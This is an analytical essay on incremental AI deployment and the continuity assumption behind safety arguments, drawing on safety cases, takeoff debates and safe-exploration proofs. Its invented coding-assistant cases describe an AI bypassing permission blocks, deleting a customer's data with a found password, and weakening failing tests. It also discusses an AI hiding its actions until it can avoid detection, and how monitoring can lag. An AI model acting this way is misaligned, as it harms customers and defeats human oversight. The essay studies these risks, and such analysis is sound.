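# Incremental deployment and the continuity assumption in safety arguments

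## Incremental deployment and the safety argument built on it

Incremental deployment is the practice of releasing an AI system in steps and observing it between steps. Large AI developers commonly work this way, and some, especially OpenAI, also offer the practice as a reason to think their systems are safe. They argue roughly that the current system has done no serious harm and the next one differs from it only slightly, so the next one will probably do no serious harm either. They also argue that if it begins to do serious harm, the developer will notice and withdraw it.

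That reasoning depends on a continuity assumption, which is that a small change in what a developer deploys causes only a small change in risk. For many technologies, this assumption is so ordinary that people don't state it. For example, a car with a slightly larger engine is slightly more dangerous. People disagree about whether the assumption holds for AI, and about how much of the argument is still valid where it doesn't.

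### What counts as a step

Suppose a software company sells a coding assistant, a language model that suggests changes to a customer's program. At first, 200 programmers use it, and they read each suggestion before pasting it in. After three months without incident, the company opens the assistant to 20,000 programmers. Later, the company lets the assistant edit files directly, and programmers review the edits afterwards. Then it lets the assistant work overnight, so a programmer can set a task in the evening and return the next morning to hundreds of edits that nobody watched it make.

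Each of these changes is a deployment step, even though the model stayed the same. More users make more varied requests, and rare faults appear more often. If each programmer asks for 50 suggestions a day, 200 programmers get 10,000 a day, and a fault that occurs once in a million suggestions appears about every hundred days. With 20,000 programmers, it appears daily. Write access removes the check by a person who used to read the suggestions first. With overnight work, up to fourteen hours can pass before anyone sees a mistake.

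Replacing a model with a stronger one is also a deployment step, and so is letting the company's own staff use the stronger model before any customer does. Internal deployment is easy to overlook because nothing reaches the public. Yet the maker of the coding assistant may well use the new version on its own code, including the code that monitors the assistant. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

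Between steps, developers monitor the system by collecting and reviewing records of what it does in use. The maker of the coding assistant might count the edits that programmers undo, scan new code for anything that touches passwords, and have a second AI model read the assistant's logs. Large developers monitor more heavily. For its own training runs and tests, OpenAI starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. For the gravest alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. The two limits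 add up to an hour, which is short compared with a fourteen-hour night but long compared with the few seconds a program needs to delete a database.

The behaviour observed so far may also be a poor sample of what comes next. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which a system learned its behaviour, or in which people observed it, and those it now meets. The first 200 users of the coding assistant were probably enthusiasts who wrote websites in two or three popular languages. The 20,000 include a hospital with thirty-year-old database code, and three months of good suggestions about websites are weak evidence that the assistant will handle that code well. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), put this difficulty at the centre of the safety problem. As models grow smarter, he argued, they work in environments less and less like their training,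 and people find it hard to be sure how they will act there. A shift can also happen when the developer changes nothing. Pachocki added that models' surroundings are changing fast, since models now have to deal with many other AI systems.

### Safety cases

In other dangerous industries, a company has to argue in writing that a system is safe before putting it into use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that people can use a system safely enough in the particular setting it is meant for. It has four parts: objectives that state what "safe enough" means, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that sets the conditions under which the case holds. The system is presumed unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise.

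For the coding assistant, the objective might be a chance below one in 10,000 per year of destroying a customer's data, and the scope might be 20,000 users with suggestions only. Write access would then fall outside the scope, and the company would have to give its reviewers a new argument. Such a limit is one way to quantify how small a step must be, and Buhl and colleagues include one in an illustrative safety case for a current model. Their case allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and supporting software, and for a certain amount of further training. Once the model exceeds those allowances, the developer must prepare a new case.

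*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case" without adopting much of the method. According to the paper, British regulators first formally adopted safety cases in 1965, for nuclear power. In the older industries, a safety case follows a system from its first design to its scrapping. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and test flights without a crash are one piece of evidence among many. Much AI work, the paper argues, treats a model as safe because the developer looked for problems at the point of release and found none. This criticism applies directly to incremental deployment, where the main evidence is that nothing has gone seriously wrong so far.

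OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and does not claim that the company has reached the older standard. OpenAI wants structured safety documents before any of its most advanced training runs continues, but concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

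### Where the strategy came from

Deploying in steps is much older than AI. Software companies commonly send a new version to one user in a hundred, watch the error rates, and then widen the release or withdraw it. Drug companies test a new medicine on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then often thousands, and can halt at any stage. The drug stays the same as the number of patients grows, whereas AI developers change the model as well as the number of users.

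The best-known early case in AI is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The model could write passable paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI feared that people would use it for deception, so the company first published only a small version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It released larger versions in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Solaiman et al. (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that staged release left time between models to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Others used this time too, and OpenAI's timeline of those months includes a tool for detecting machine-written text, a public website for trying the released models, and a similar model from university researchers who also held back their largest versions.

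By early 2025, OpenAI had a theory to support its practice of incremental deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment* bases this theory on a change in the company's view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a person. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump, unlike anything before it. On that view, developers could learn little from current systems, and the best they could do was treat them with exaggerated caution, as practice. OpenAI gave GPT-2 as an example of this caution. It now expected a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and thought the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

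Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. The GPT-2 release dates support him. OpenAI made four releases over nine months, with analysis in between, which is incremental deployment although OpenAI did not call it that. His second complaint, reported by Fortune (2025), matters more for safety. He argued that the post subtly tipped the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A safety case starts from the opposite presumption, that a model should not be released until there is evidence that it is safe.

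OpenAI's account of GPT-2 has since changed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that the strategy had been "quite controversial at the time" and was now the industry standard. A few months later, in *Our principles* (2026), he called the fear about GPT-2 a "misplaced worry" but credited it with leading the company to iterative deployment, OpenAI's usual name for the strategy. Part of his reason for the strategy was that people need time to contend with each level of capability before the next arrives. He also said it was not meant as the only safety strategy.

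In 2025 OpenAI stressed how much can be learned from deployment, but its more recent wording attaches conditions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published in July, still holds that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so it pairs pre-release testing with limited, monitored deployment and the ability to intervene, pause or roll back (withdraw the new version and restore an earlier one). By the end of November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, were calling for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want developers to show that enough safeguards are in place before a model passes each capability threshold. They did not say where the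 first threshold should be.

The steps in public releases have come closer together since GPT-2, which took nine months to go through a comparable process. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI tested the model internally first, so the public interval is only part of the time during which it was observed.

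### The argument in five premises

Developers seldom write the safety argument out in full. Put as strongly as possible, it has five premises:

1. Record: the present deployment has been acceptably safe.
2. Small step: the next deployment differs little from the present one.
3. Continuity: small differences in what the developer deploys cause only small changes in risk.
4. Detection: if risk rises a little, monitoring notices before serious harm follows.
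5. Reversal: once monitoring has noticed, the developer can and will stop or go back.

The conclusion is that the next deployment will do no serious harm. Either it will be acceptably safe, or the developer will withdraw it in time.

The first three premises imply that risk after the step will be close to the risk before it, which was acceptable. Risk close to an acceptable level may still be slightly too high, and the last two premises address that possibility.

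The words "a little" in the fourth premise matter, though people often drop them. Monitoring takes time, so it works on trouble that starts small or grows slowly, and small steps and continuity are the reasons to expect that kind of trouble. If monitoring could catch any change for the worse in time, detection and reversal would be enough, and a company could deploy any system in one leap and withdraw it at the first bad sign. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) rests Google DeepMind's safety plan on what it calls approximate continuity, a premise similar to the third but about capabilities rather than risk.

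To justify write access, the maker of the coding assistant would fill in the premises roughly as follows. Twenty thousand programmers have used the assistant for six months, and its suggestions have caused no serious failure. The model and the customers are the same as before, and the only change is that programmers no longer paste in the edits themselves. They were already accepting nine suggestions in ten, so bad edits should become slightly more common but no worse in kind. Logs and automated tests will show any rise within a day, and a single setting turns write access off again. The argument is respectable, and most engineers would probably accept it.

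The argument then repeats. Once the assistant has had write access for six months without serious harm, those six months become the record that supports the next step, letting it work alone overnight. The company has to show only that the overnight assistant resembles last month's assistant, not that it resembles the one that offered suggestions to 200 enthusiasts. This is mathematical induction. If the first deployment is safe, and each safe deployment leads either to another safe one or to a timely withdrawal, then the whole series is free of serious harm, however long it runs.

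The record is the only premise renewed in this way. The other four must hold again at every step, for a system that is a little less familiar each time. Small increases in risk, each tolerable, may also add up to a large one. And because the argument sets no endpoint, the same reasoning that justified moving the assistant from suggestions to overnight work would, after enough steps, justify letting it run the company.

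### One false premise at a time

The conclusion needs all five premises. In each of the following cases, all of them invented, four are true and one is false.

For six months, the assistant has been suggesting a password-reset routine whose supposedly random codes an attacker could predict. Hundreds of customers now run it. Nobody has exploited the flaw yet, so the logs look clean, and the company trusts the assistant's record enough to grant it write access. Monitoring that looks for changes would not detect the flaw, because it is no worse than before, and a rollback would restore a version with the same fault. The risk was too high from the start and has not changed. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a similar caution about OpenAI's own tests, saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

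A deployment can also go wrong when the record is sound but the step is large. In one hypothetical case, a company announces version 4.1, and everyone from the sales staff to the safety reviewers treats it as maintenance. It is actually a new model, trained with thirty times the computing power and given three new permissions. The continuity assumption covers only small differences, so it doesn't apply to this release. On its first night, the assistant rewrites the access rules in several hundred customers' systems. The company's monitoring is good at spotting a slightly higher rate of bad edits over a day, but by the time it raises the alarm, a hospital has gone a night without its records.

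Continuity can fail even when the difference is tiny. For example, a company might let an assistant that can already read 10,000 files read one more, a forty-line settings file. The system has hardly changed by any ordinary count of files or permissions, but the new file contains the administrator's password for a customer's entire database. While trying to clear an error, the assistant uses the password and deletes the data, including the backups, in under a minute. The alert goes out promptly and an engineer revokes access at once, but the data is already gone. Either response would have been fast enough for the gradual rise in bad edits that everybody expected.

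Detection can fail without any visible incident. The company lengthens overnight sessions from fourteen hours to fifteen. At fourteen hours, the assistant almost never made a failing test pass by weakening it, but at fifteen it does so slightly more often. The monitors count crashes, undone edits and complaints, and a weakened test produces none of them. The extra risk on any one night is trivial, but the problem goes unnoticed for two years, and one of the faults that the tests should have caught ends up in a program that calculates drug doses.

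In the last case, everyone knows about the problem. Monitoring shows on the second day that the new version sometimes copies customers' private data into public files, and the engineers recommend a rollback. But customers have converted their projects to a format that the old version cannot read, and some now plan their workday around the overnight runs. Managers decide to leave the assistant on while the engineers write a repair. The repair takes three weeks, and the serious leak happens in the second week. The outcome would be the same if rolling back were easy but the managers did not want to lose a large contract.

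### Why the strategy attracts people

Despite these problems, incremental deployment has few good alternatives. Nobody can test the coding assistant on every program it might meet, since the number of possible texts of a thousand characters alone has nearly 2,000 digits. A mathematical proof of good behaviour would avoid the need for such testing, but it requires a theory of how a model carries its training over to new situations. Pachocki wrote that no satisfactory theory of this kind exists and that one seems unlikely soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. The five premises require only a claim about the next step, which a developer can support with observation instead of such a theory.

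The observations provide evidence that laboratory tests often cannot, because they show what 20,000 programmers actually ask for, which a tester would have to imagine. During limited internal use in 2026, an OpenAI model built to work alone for very long periods behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training, and added monitoring that follows a whole session instead of single actions. When it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. By the company's own account, detection and reversal both worked, and the resulting tests are better than any it would have written beforehand. Companies can also reverse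 course when doing so is expensive. The following month, OpenAI reported that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards.

If the company holds the coding assistant back and improves it in private for three years before releasing it, customers will face one very large change instead of ten small ones, with no experience of anything similar. This argument will not persuade someone who would rather the company did not build the stronger assistant at all. For those who assume the company will build it, this is probably the best argument for incremental deployment.

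Defenders of incremental deployment also acknowledge its limits. OpenAI called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Shah and colleagues value continuity because it lets them test their approach and find its mistakes as capabilities improve, and they list staged deployment among the remedies for an AI system's honest errors. But they focus on harm severe enough to damage humanity significantly, and they write that a developer cannot wait for such harm to happen before deciding how to prevent it.

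## What is assumed to be continuous, and relative to what

The continuity premise is hard to check because nobody can measure risk directly. Google DeepMind's approximate continuity assumption is easier to check because it concerns capabilities. Shah and colleagues assume that the general capabilities of AI systems grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort. They don't assume smooth growth over calendar time, so capabilities can surge when these inputs surge without violating the assumption.

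### Approximate continuity

The continuity is only approximate because Shah and colleagues can tolerate some sudden improvements, within three limits.

The safety argument assumes that no single improvement will take a model from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. A jump from "never" to "sometimes" is less worrying, because the most feared harms require complex plans, and an unreliable model will usually fail somewhere along the way. If an attack has 20 stages and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 1% of the time. But there is still some reason for worry, because raising the success rate on each stage from 80% to 99%, which looks like a moderate gain, raises the success rate of the whole attack to 82%.

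Surprises must also not be too frequent. A company can put its other work aside to deal with one unexpected skill, but it can't do that all the time. And a surprise must not be too general. If the coding assistant suddenly became superb at finding security holes but its other skills stayed the same, it might still be poor at working out which customers run the faulty code, which would limit the damage it could do.

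Only the limit on size is even roughly quantified. Shah and colleagues review past cases for models that went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step of scaling, and they find few. They don't say how many surprises a year would be too many, so two people could look at the same year of releases and disagree about whether approximate continuity had held.

If the continuity assumption holds, DeepMind can extrapolate current trends, plan for the abilities likely to arise over the next several increases in scale, and build defences shortly before it needs them, instead of preparing for arbitrarily powerful AI. For example, it can strengthen the sealed environments that contain its models before any model can copy itself out. Without the assumption, DeepMind would need wide safety margins against many abilities at once, which in the extreme case would be impractical. Extrapolation requires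 knowing what present models can do. Shah and colleagues favour iterative deployment partly for this reason, since users will probably find abilities that the company missed.

### From inputs to consequences

A safety argument needs three links. More inputs produce more capability. Capability, together with the details of training, produces behaviour, which is what the system does with its abilities. Behaviour in a particular setting produces consequences. Approximate continuity covers only the first link.

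Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, treats behaviour differently from capability. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said a new model was unlikely to be unexpectedly capable, but that how "evil" a model is could change significantly from one model to the next. That depends on exactly how the developer does post-training (the later stages of training, which shape how a model acts), where small changes can have big effects. He therefore wants the developer to test each new model before deploying it if the safety case depends on the model's good behaviour, but is content with recent tests of the previous model if the case depends on limited abilities.

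A small calculation shows how capability can rise smoothly while harm jumps. Let *x* be the inputs used to train the coding assistant, as a multiple of those used for today's version, and let its score on a broad programming test be

C = 50 + 20 log₁₀ *x*.

Each doubling of the inputs adds about six points, without surprises. Now suppose that the assistant sometimes meets a block on files it has no permission to read, and that its behaviour depends on whether it is good enough to find a way round:

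B = 0 if C is below 60, and B = 1 if C is 60 or more.

The assistant asks an engineer for permission when B is 0 and bypasses the block when B is 1. The number of customers harmed is H = 500B, because 500 customers keep private data behind such blocks.

The company trains versions with *x* equal to 1, 2 and 3. They score 50, 56 and 59.5, exactly as the formula predicts, and they harm nobody. The next version, with *x* equal to 4, scores 62, also as predicted, but it exposes the data of 500 customers. Smaller steps would not have given much warning, because the harm goes from nothing to its maximum between *x* = 3.1 and *x* = 3.2, while the score rises by less than a third of a point.

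Harm is a composite function, H(B(C(*x*))). If all three functions are continuous, so is the composite, but a jump in any one of them can make the composite jump. A later function can also remove a jump. If the company keeps the private data on machines that the assistant can't reach, H is zero whatever B is. Narrow permissions are valuable because they limit the harm even when behaviour changes abruptly.

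A real system's behaviour might change abruptly if it had a reason to wait. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, described such a case in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He agreed that before any AI can hide its actions completely from its programmers, one will be able to hide 95% of what its actions mean. But he said that this AI would not act, because it would expect to get caught. The ability to hide could therefore grow gradually while the hidden actions began all at once. According to Reed (2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving expects a break for a different reason, with a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence.

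An AI's effects don't grow smoothly with its ability either. Yudkowsky pointed out that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would do little good, because design is no longer what delays vaccines. An AI could get better at vaccine design for years with almost no visible effect, until something removed the real cause of delay.

### Inputs and calendar time

Shah and colleagues assume continuity relative to inputs, but monitoring and repair take days and weeks of calendar time. This difference hardly matters while inputs grow steadily, but it would become very important if AI systems began to do the research themselves, because inputs could then grow much faster.

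Suppose a developer's total inputs grow tenfold in 24 months and it releases a model every six months. Each model then uses about 1.8 times the inputs of the one before. If automated research shortens the time for tenfold growth to three months and the release schedule stays the same, each model uses a hundred times the inputs of the one before. Capability may still be a smooth function of inputs, but the developer now observes it at points much farther apart. To return to increments of 1.8 times, it would have to release a model about every 23 days, and would have only that long to observe each one before the next, instead of six months.

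Growth in recent years has been faster than the 24-month figure. Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, while better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Together, these estimates imply that effective computing power, which takes account of better software, grew roughly elevenfold a year. They also cite the researcher Tom Davidson's model of the period in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human cognitive work, by economic value, to nearly all of it. Davidson's median estimate for that period is three years, with effective computing power growing ten-thousandfold, or tenfold every nine months.

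| Time for inputs to grow tenfold | Growth between six-monthly releases | Growth in one month |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.8 times | 1.1 times |
| 9 months (Davidson's median) | 4.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 months | 100 times | 2.2 times |

The blog Astral Codex Ten, discussing Davidson's model, compared this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest. Each point is about as high as the points a millimetre away, but skiing down the face would still be dangerous.

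The last column of the table affects how DeepMind can use its tests. Rohin Shah told 80,000 Hours that the company sets its alarm thresholds somewhat below the level it considers dangerous. He argued that if the tests raised no alarm a month ago, the current model won't have crossed that whole buffer. This is reasonable if inputs grow tenfold in 24 months, since they then grow about 10% in a month. If they grow tenfold in three months, they more than double in a month, and the buffer would have to be much wider. Shah accepts that progress could become very fast in calendar time, but he thinks a developer could still forecast it from the computing power and labour it expects to spend. This suggests timing the tests by inputs instead of by months.

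How fast the inputs could grow depends partly on how much AI research improves AI. Shah and colleagues use a standard growth model. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so that research effort is proportional to A. Then

dA/dt = *k*A^γ, with γ = 1 + λ − β.

Here *k* is a constant, λ measures how much progress extra research effort brings, and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If λ is larger than β, then γ is above 1 and each doubling of A takes less time than the one before. For example, if the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, the tenth takes about seven weeks. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings fit into five years, though in reality some resource would run out first. If λ is smaller than β, the doublings get slower.

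The evidence doesn't settle which case applies. Computer chess has the best data. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.83 for its ratio of λ to β, with a standard error of 0.15, so the doublings would probably slow down. In four other fields the median estimate is above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model also leaves out experiments, which use computing power and could slow everything down.

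Even in the explosive case, the curve has no break until the very end. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also points out that each step in such feedback loops is only a little faster than the last. Strictly speaking, then, there is no discontinuity, but if growth became fast enough quickly enough, people would experience something much like one.

Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, estimated a 60% or greater chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which has an interest in the subject, but he described his view as reluctant. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the same date at a bit below 30%, up from around 15%. A safety argument for the next few years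 therefore can't treat much faster growth in inputs as a remote possibility.

### Whether safety work can keep pace

DeepMind replies that AI will speed up safety work too. Shah and colleagues grant that expert-level automated research could well bring a large jump relative to calendar time. But the same AI could help with monitoring and safety planning, so the jump would look closer to trend when measured against the amount of thinking that had gone into preparing for it. In his interview, Rohin Shah added that safety research closely resembles capabilities research, at least if it mostly consists of finding what goes wrong with current models, forecasting a little, and fixing it. A company willing to devote the computing power could therefore speed up both in the same way.

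Suppose he is right, and AI speeds up safety work exactly as much as the other work it does. The maker of the coding assistant needs 30 days to deal with a serious fault. For 24 of those days the work is reading logs, finding the cause, and writing and testing a repair, all of which AI can do. People spend the other six days deciding whether to withdraw the version, telling customers, and waiting for them to install the repair.

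Now everything that AI does becomes eight times faster. Its 24 days of work shrink to three, so the whole response takes nine days instead of 30. But the developer's inputs also grow eight times faster, increasing tenfold in three months instead of 24 months. They grow by about 25% during the nine-day response, compared with about 10% during the old 30-day one. Even if AI did its share instantly, they would grow by 16% in the six days that people still need. So the company can fall behind even if AI speeds up safety work as much as it speeds up research.

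Rohin Shah himself raised a similar problem about governments. He said that governance takes different skills from research, so an AI that greatly accelerates research may not accelerate governance, and that society may be unwilling to use it for governance anyway. He did not know what to do about this.

In a talk on automated AI research, Lermen disputes even the equal speed-up. He argues that automation will accelerate capabilities more than alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), and that oversight breaks down at scale. Redwood Research forecasts especially strong gains on large software tasks whose results are easy and inexpensive to check, which gives his argument some support. Raising a test score is usually such a task, but it is much harder to check whether a monitor will catch misconduct that nobody has yet imagined. The AI doing the safety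 work would also be a recent model, so the developer would first have to establish that it behaves well.

DeepMind's reply probably works for log reading and other work done entirely on computers, which may account for most of the hours worked. For the rest, the developer can slow the growth of inputs instead. When OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, its staff had two more weeks in which those models could not become more capable. Proposals for compulsory waiting periods between steps rely on the same effect.

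### Which curve matters

People argued about continuity in AI long before any company used it in a safety plan, and they often meant different things by it. Christiano set out an influential version in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, predicting a "slow takeoff" in which world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% at the time, so even the "slow" scenario is an economic upheaval. His prediction is about calendar time and economic consequences, while DeepMind's assumption is about inputs and capability, so either could be true without the other.

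Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The slightly worse one would have almost as much effect on growth and military power as the later one, so the most powerful systems would arrive in a world that weaker systems had already transformed.

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first, but rejected the inference that its effects would be only slightly smaller. A system may contain 19 of the 20 insights that its successor needs and still have much less than 95% of the successor's effect. The prototypes that the Wright brothers built before their first aeroplane were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Chimpanzees share most of our brain design but have far less than a tenth of our effect on the planet. He wrote that some outputs do vary smoothly with inputs, but that this isn't usually true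 of the chain from technology through cognition to impact. That chain is almost the same as the one from inputs through capability and behaviour to consequences.

Christiano's essay answers the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will be trying to make AI useful, so its usefulness should improve more steadily. This is a good argument about usefulness, and companies do now sell imperfect models to many people. But safety cases are about harm, and few developers are trying to make harm increase steadily, so the argument gives less reason to expect harm to increase smoothly.

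In *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit (2022) tried to explain why such debates make so little progress. He suspected that people's intuitions about continuity come more from how they do mathematics than from observations of the world, so single pieces of evidence rarely change their minds. He distinguished a true step from a slope so steep that it looks like a step from a distance. A slope includes intermediate systems, such as an AI that has begun to deceive people but is still bad at it. A developer who tests for deception throughout training could catch that system, learn from it, and slow down or stop.

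Kulveit also stressed that "continuity does not imply safety". Even if developers aligned each individual system almost perfectly, he wrote, people could still end up powerless in a world they no longer understood. He added that how sudden progress looks can depend on what it is plotted against. Progress in AI programs that play the board game Go looks much less sudden when plotted against the effort spent on learning than against the date.

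In the discussion under the essay, one reader asked how a steep slope would help if an AI went from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit replied that the developer controls the learning and can halt it, given oversight that reacts fast enough. That seems right, but the developer would need to have such oversight in place beforehand and be willing to use it. The reader, who expected the change to take a year or two, thought competition would rule out a pause. Another reader observed that a continuous change is as bad as a sudden one once it is faster than people can respond.

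In the same discussion, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares raised the most awkward objection for a safety case. They grant that someone will be able to draw smooth curves through the history of AI afterwards, but doubt that those curves will be the ones with the most practical impact, or that anyone can pick out the right ones in advance. Soares expected sudden progress to come mainly from new systems on steeper curves, rather than from leaps by existing systems. AlphaZero, which taught itself Go, was a rebuilt design rather than its predecessor AlphaGo with a little more training. Kulveit answered that he could equally well find jumps in quantities nobody cares about, and that the real disagreement is about the quantities that matter.

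DeepMind's assumption is open to this objection because research effort is one of its inputs. Once AI does the research, the amount of effort depends on how capable the AI is, so capability affects an input as well as being the output. A developer that measured the effort only afterwards could make almost any leap in capability look gradual. To use approximate continuity in a safety case, the developer has to say beforehand how it will measure the inputs and which capabilities it expects them to produce.

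People have anticipated abrupt changes in other technologies. Yudkowsky's example of a misleading precursor was the first nuclear reactor. He wrote that there was an almost-critical reactor before the critical one, but only an hour before. The physicists were not surprised, though, because they knew from theory which quantity to measure as they built the reactor up, and they could see that it was close to critical. AI developers can watch test scores but, as Pachocki acknowledged, they have no comparable theory of how a model will behave in new situations.

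## Mathematical conditions under which small steps stay safe

In a few areas of machine learning, researchers have identified a quantity that determines whether small steps are safe, and have proved that the strategy works while that quantity stays within a stated bound. The proofs cover systems much simpler than the coding assistant, such as a medical stimulator, an image classifier and a bank's credit model. They are useful here because a proof requires explicit assumptions. A developer who argues that a deployment is safe because its steps are small is assuming something similar, usually without giving a figure.

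### Safe exploration

Let f(*x*) be a measure of how safe a system is at setting *x*, and let *h* be the lowest acceptable value. The function f is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant L such that, for every pair of settings,

|f(*x*) − f(*x*′)| ≤ L · d(*x*, *x*′),

where d is the distance between the settings. L is the greatest rate at which safety can change with distance. Ordinary continuity is a weaker property. It promises that a small enough step will have a small effect, but it doesn't give the size of that step, and a developer planning a release needs the size.

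Suppose safety changes by at most L per unit of distance between settings. If safety at the present setting exceeds the threshold by a margin *m*, every setting within a distance of *m*/L is safe. A margin of 1 and an L of 2 permit a step of 0.5. But if L is really 5, that step can reduce safety by 2.5 and leave the system 1.5 below the threshold. The longest step guaranteed to be safe would have been 0.2.

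The permitted step also shrinks with the margin. Suppose L is 2 but safety actually falls by 1 for each unit of distance. Starting from a margin of 1, the rule allows a step of 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, so the system approaches the threshold without crossing it. A company that kept taking steps of 0.5 because the last one had gone well would reach the threshold on its second step and cross it on its third.

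Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, built this rule into an algorithm called SafeOpt. It looks for the best setting of a system without ever trying an unsafe one. One of their test cases was electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in injured rats, where a bad choice of electrodes is often painful and sets back recovery. The user supplies L, the threshold, a list of possible settings and at least one setting already known to be safe. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

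1. For every setting, it uses a statistical model of the results so far to compute a range that very probably contains the true value of f. These ranges can narrow but never widen.
2. It enlarges the safe set. A new setting *x*′ joins if some setting *x* already in the set has a lower limit ℓ(*x*) with ℓ(*x*) − L · d(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*.
3. Within the safe set, it picks out the settings that might be the best one and those whose measurement might enlarge the set further.
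4. It tries whichever of these has the widest range, and adds the noisy result to the data.

Suppose the threshold is 2, L is 2, and the lower limit at setting 0 is 3. Then every setting up to 0.5 is safe. If the algorithm tries 0.5 and the lower limit there rises to 2.8, the new margin of 0.8 extends the safe set to 0.9. Because the step length depends on the lower limit, an uncertain measurement allows a shorter step than a precise one with the same average.

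Sui and colleagues proved that, with a probability the user chooses in advance, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually comes as close as the user likes to the best setting it can safely reach. This probability covers the whole run, which is a stronger guarantee than a separate one for each step, since fifty steps that each carry an independent 1% chance of failure have a 39% chance of at least one failure. The guarantee is possible partly because f stays the same throughout the run, whereas a developer's function changes when users and surroundings change between releases.

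In another test, SafeOpt recommended films to a user, starting from *Return of the Jedi*, and had to avoid any that the user would rate below average. A standard algorithm without the safety rule broke this limit with its fourth suggestion, while SafeOpt broke it very rarely.

### When the constants are wrong

The proof needs both L and a bound on the norm of f, which measures how irregular the function is overall. This bound determines how wide the ranges in step 1 must be. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) aimed most of their criticism in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* at this bound. They knew of no way to derive it from what engineers ordinarily know about a system. Every implementation they had seen instead set the ranges by a rule of thumb, such as two standard deviations either side of the estimate, and so lost the guarantee.

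In the experiments, SafeOpt ran 10,000 times on each of 100 artificial functions. With the two-standard-deviation rule, about 4% of all runs tried an unsafe setting, and on the worst function 29% did. With proper ranges but the norm set at a quarter of its true value, 13% of runs on the worst function tried an unsafe setting, although the algorithm was supposed to fail at most 1% of the time. With the correct norm, no runs did. However, caution kept many runs from ever getting started, 30% with the correct norm and 68% with twice the correct norm.

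Fiedler and colleagues proposed a version that needs only L and a limit on measurement error, and it had no violations in their tests. But they found L by evaluating each artificial function on a fine grid and adding 10%, which requires already knowing the function. As they acknowledge, estimating L for an unknown system means trying settings that would already have to be safe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm it replaces.

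A review from September 2026, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, still calls finding an upper bound on L "not trivial", while *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), from the same month, assumes that L is known. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nobody can certify any policy as safe without some assumption about the system's structure.

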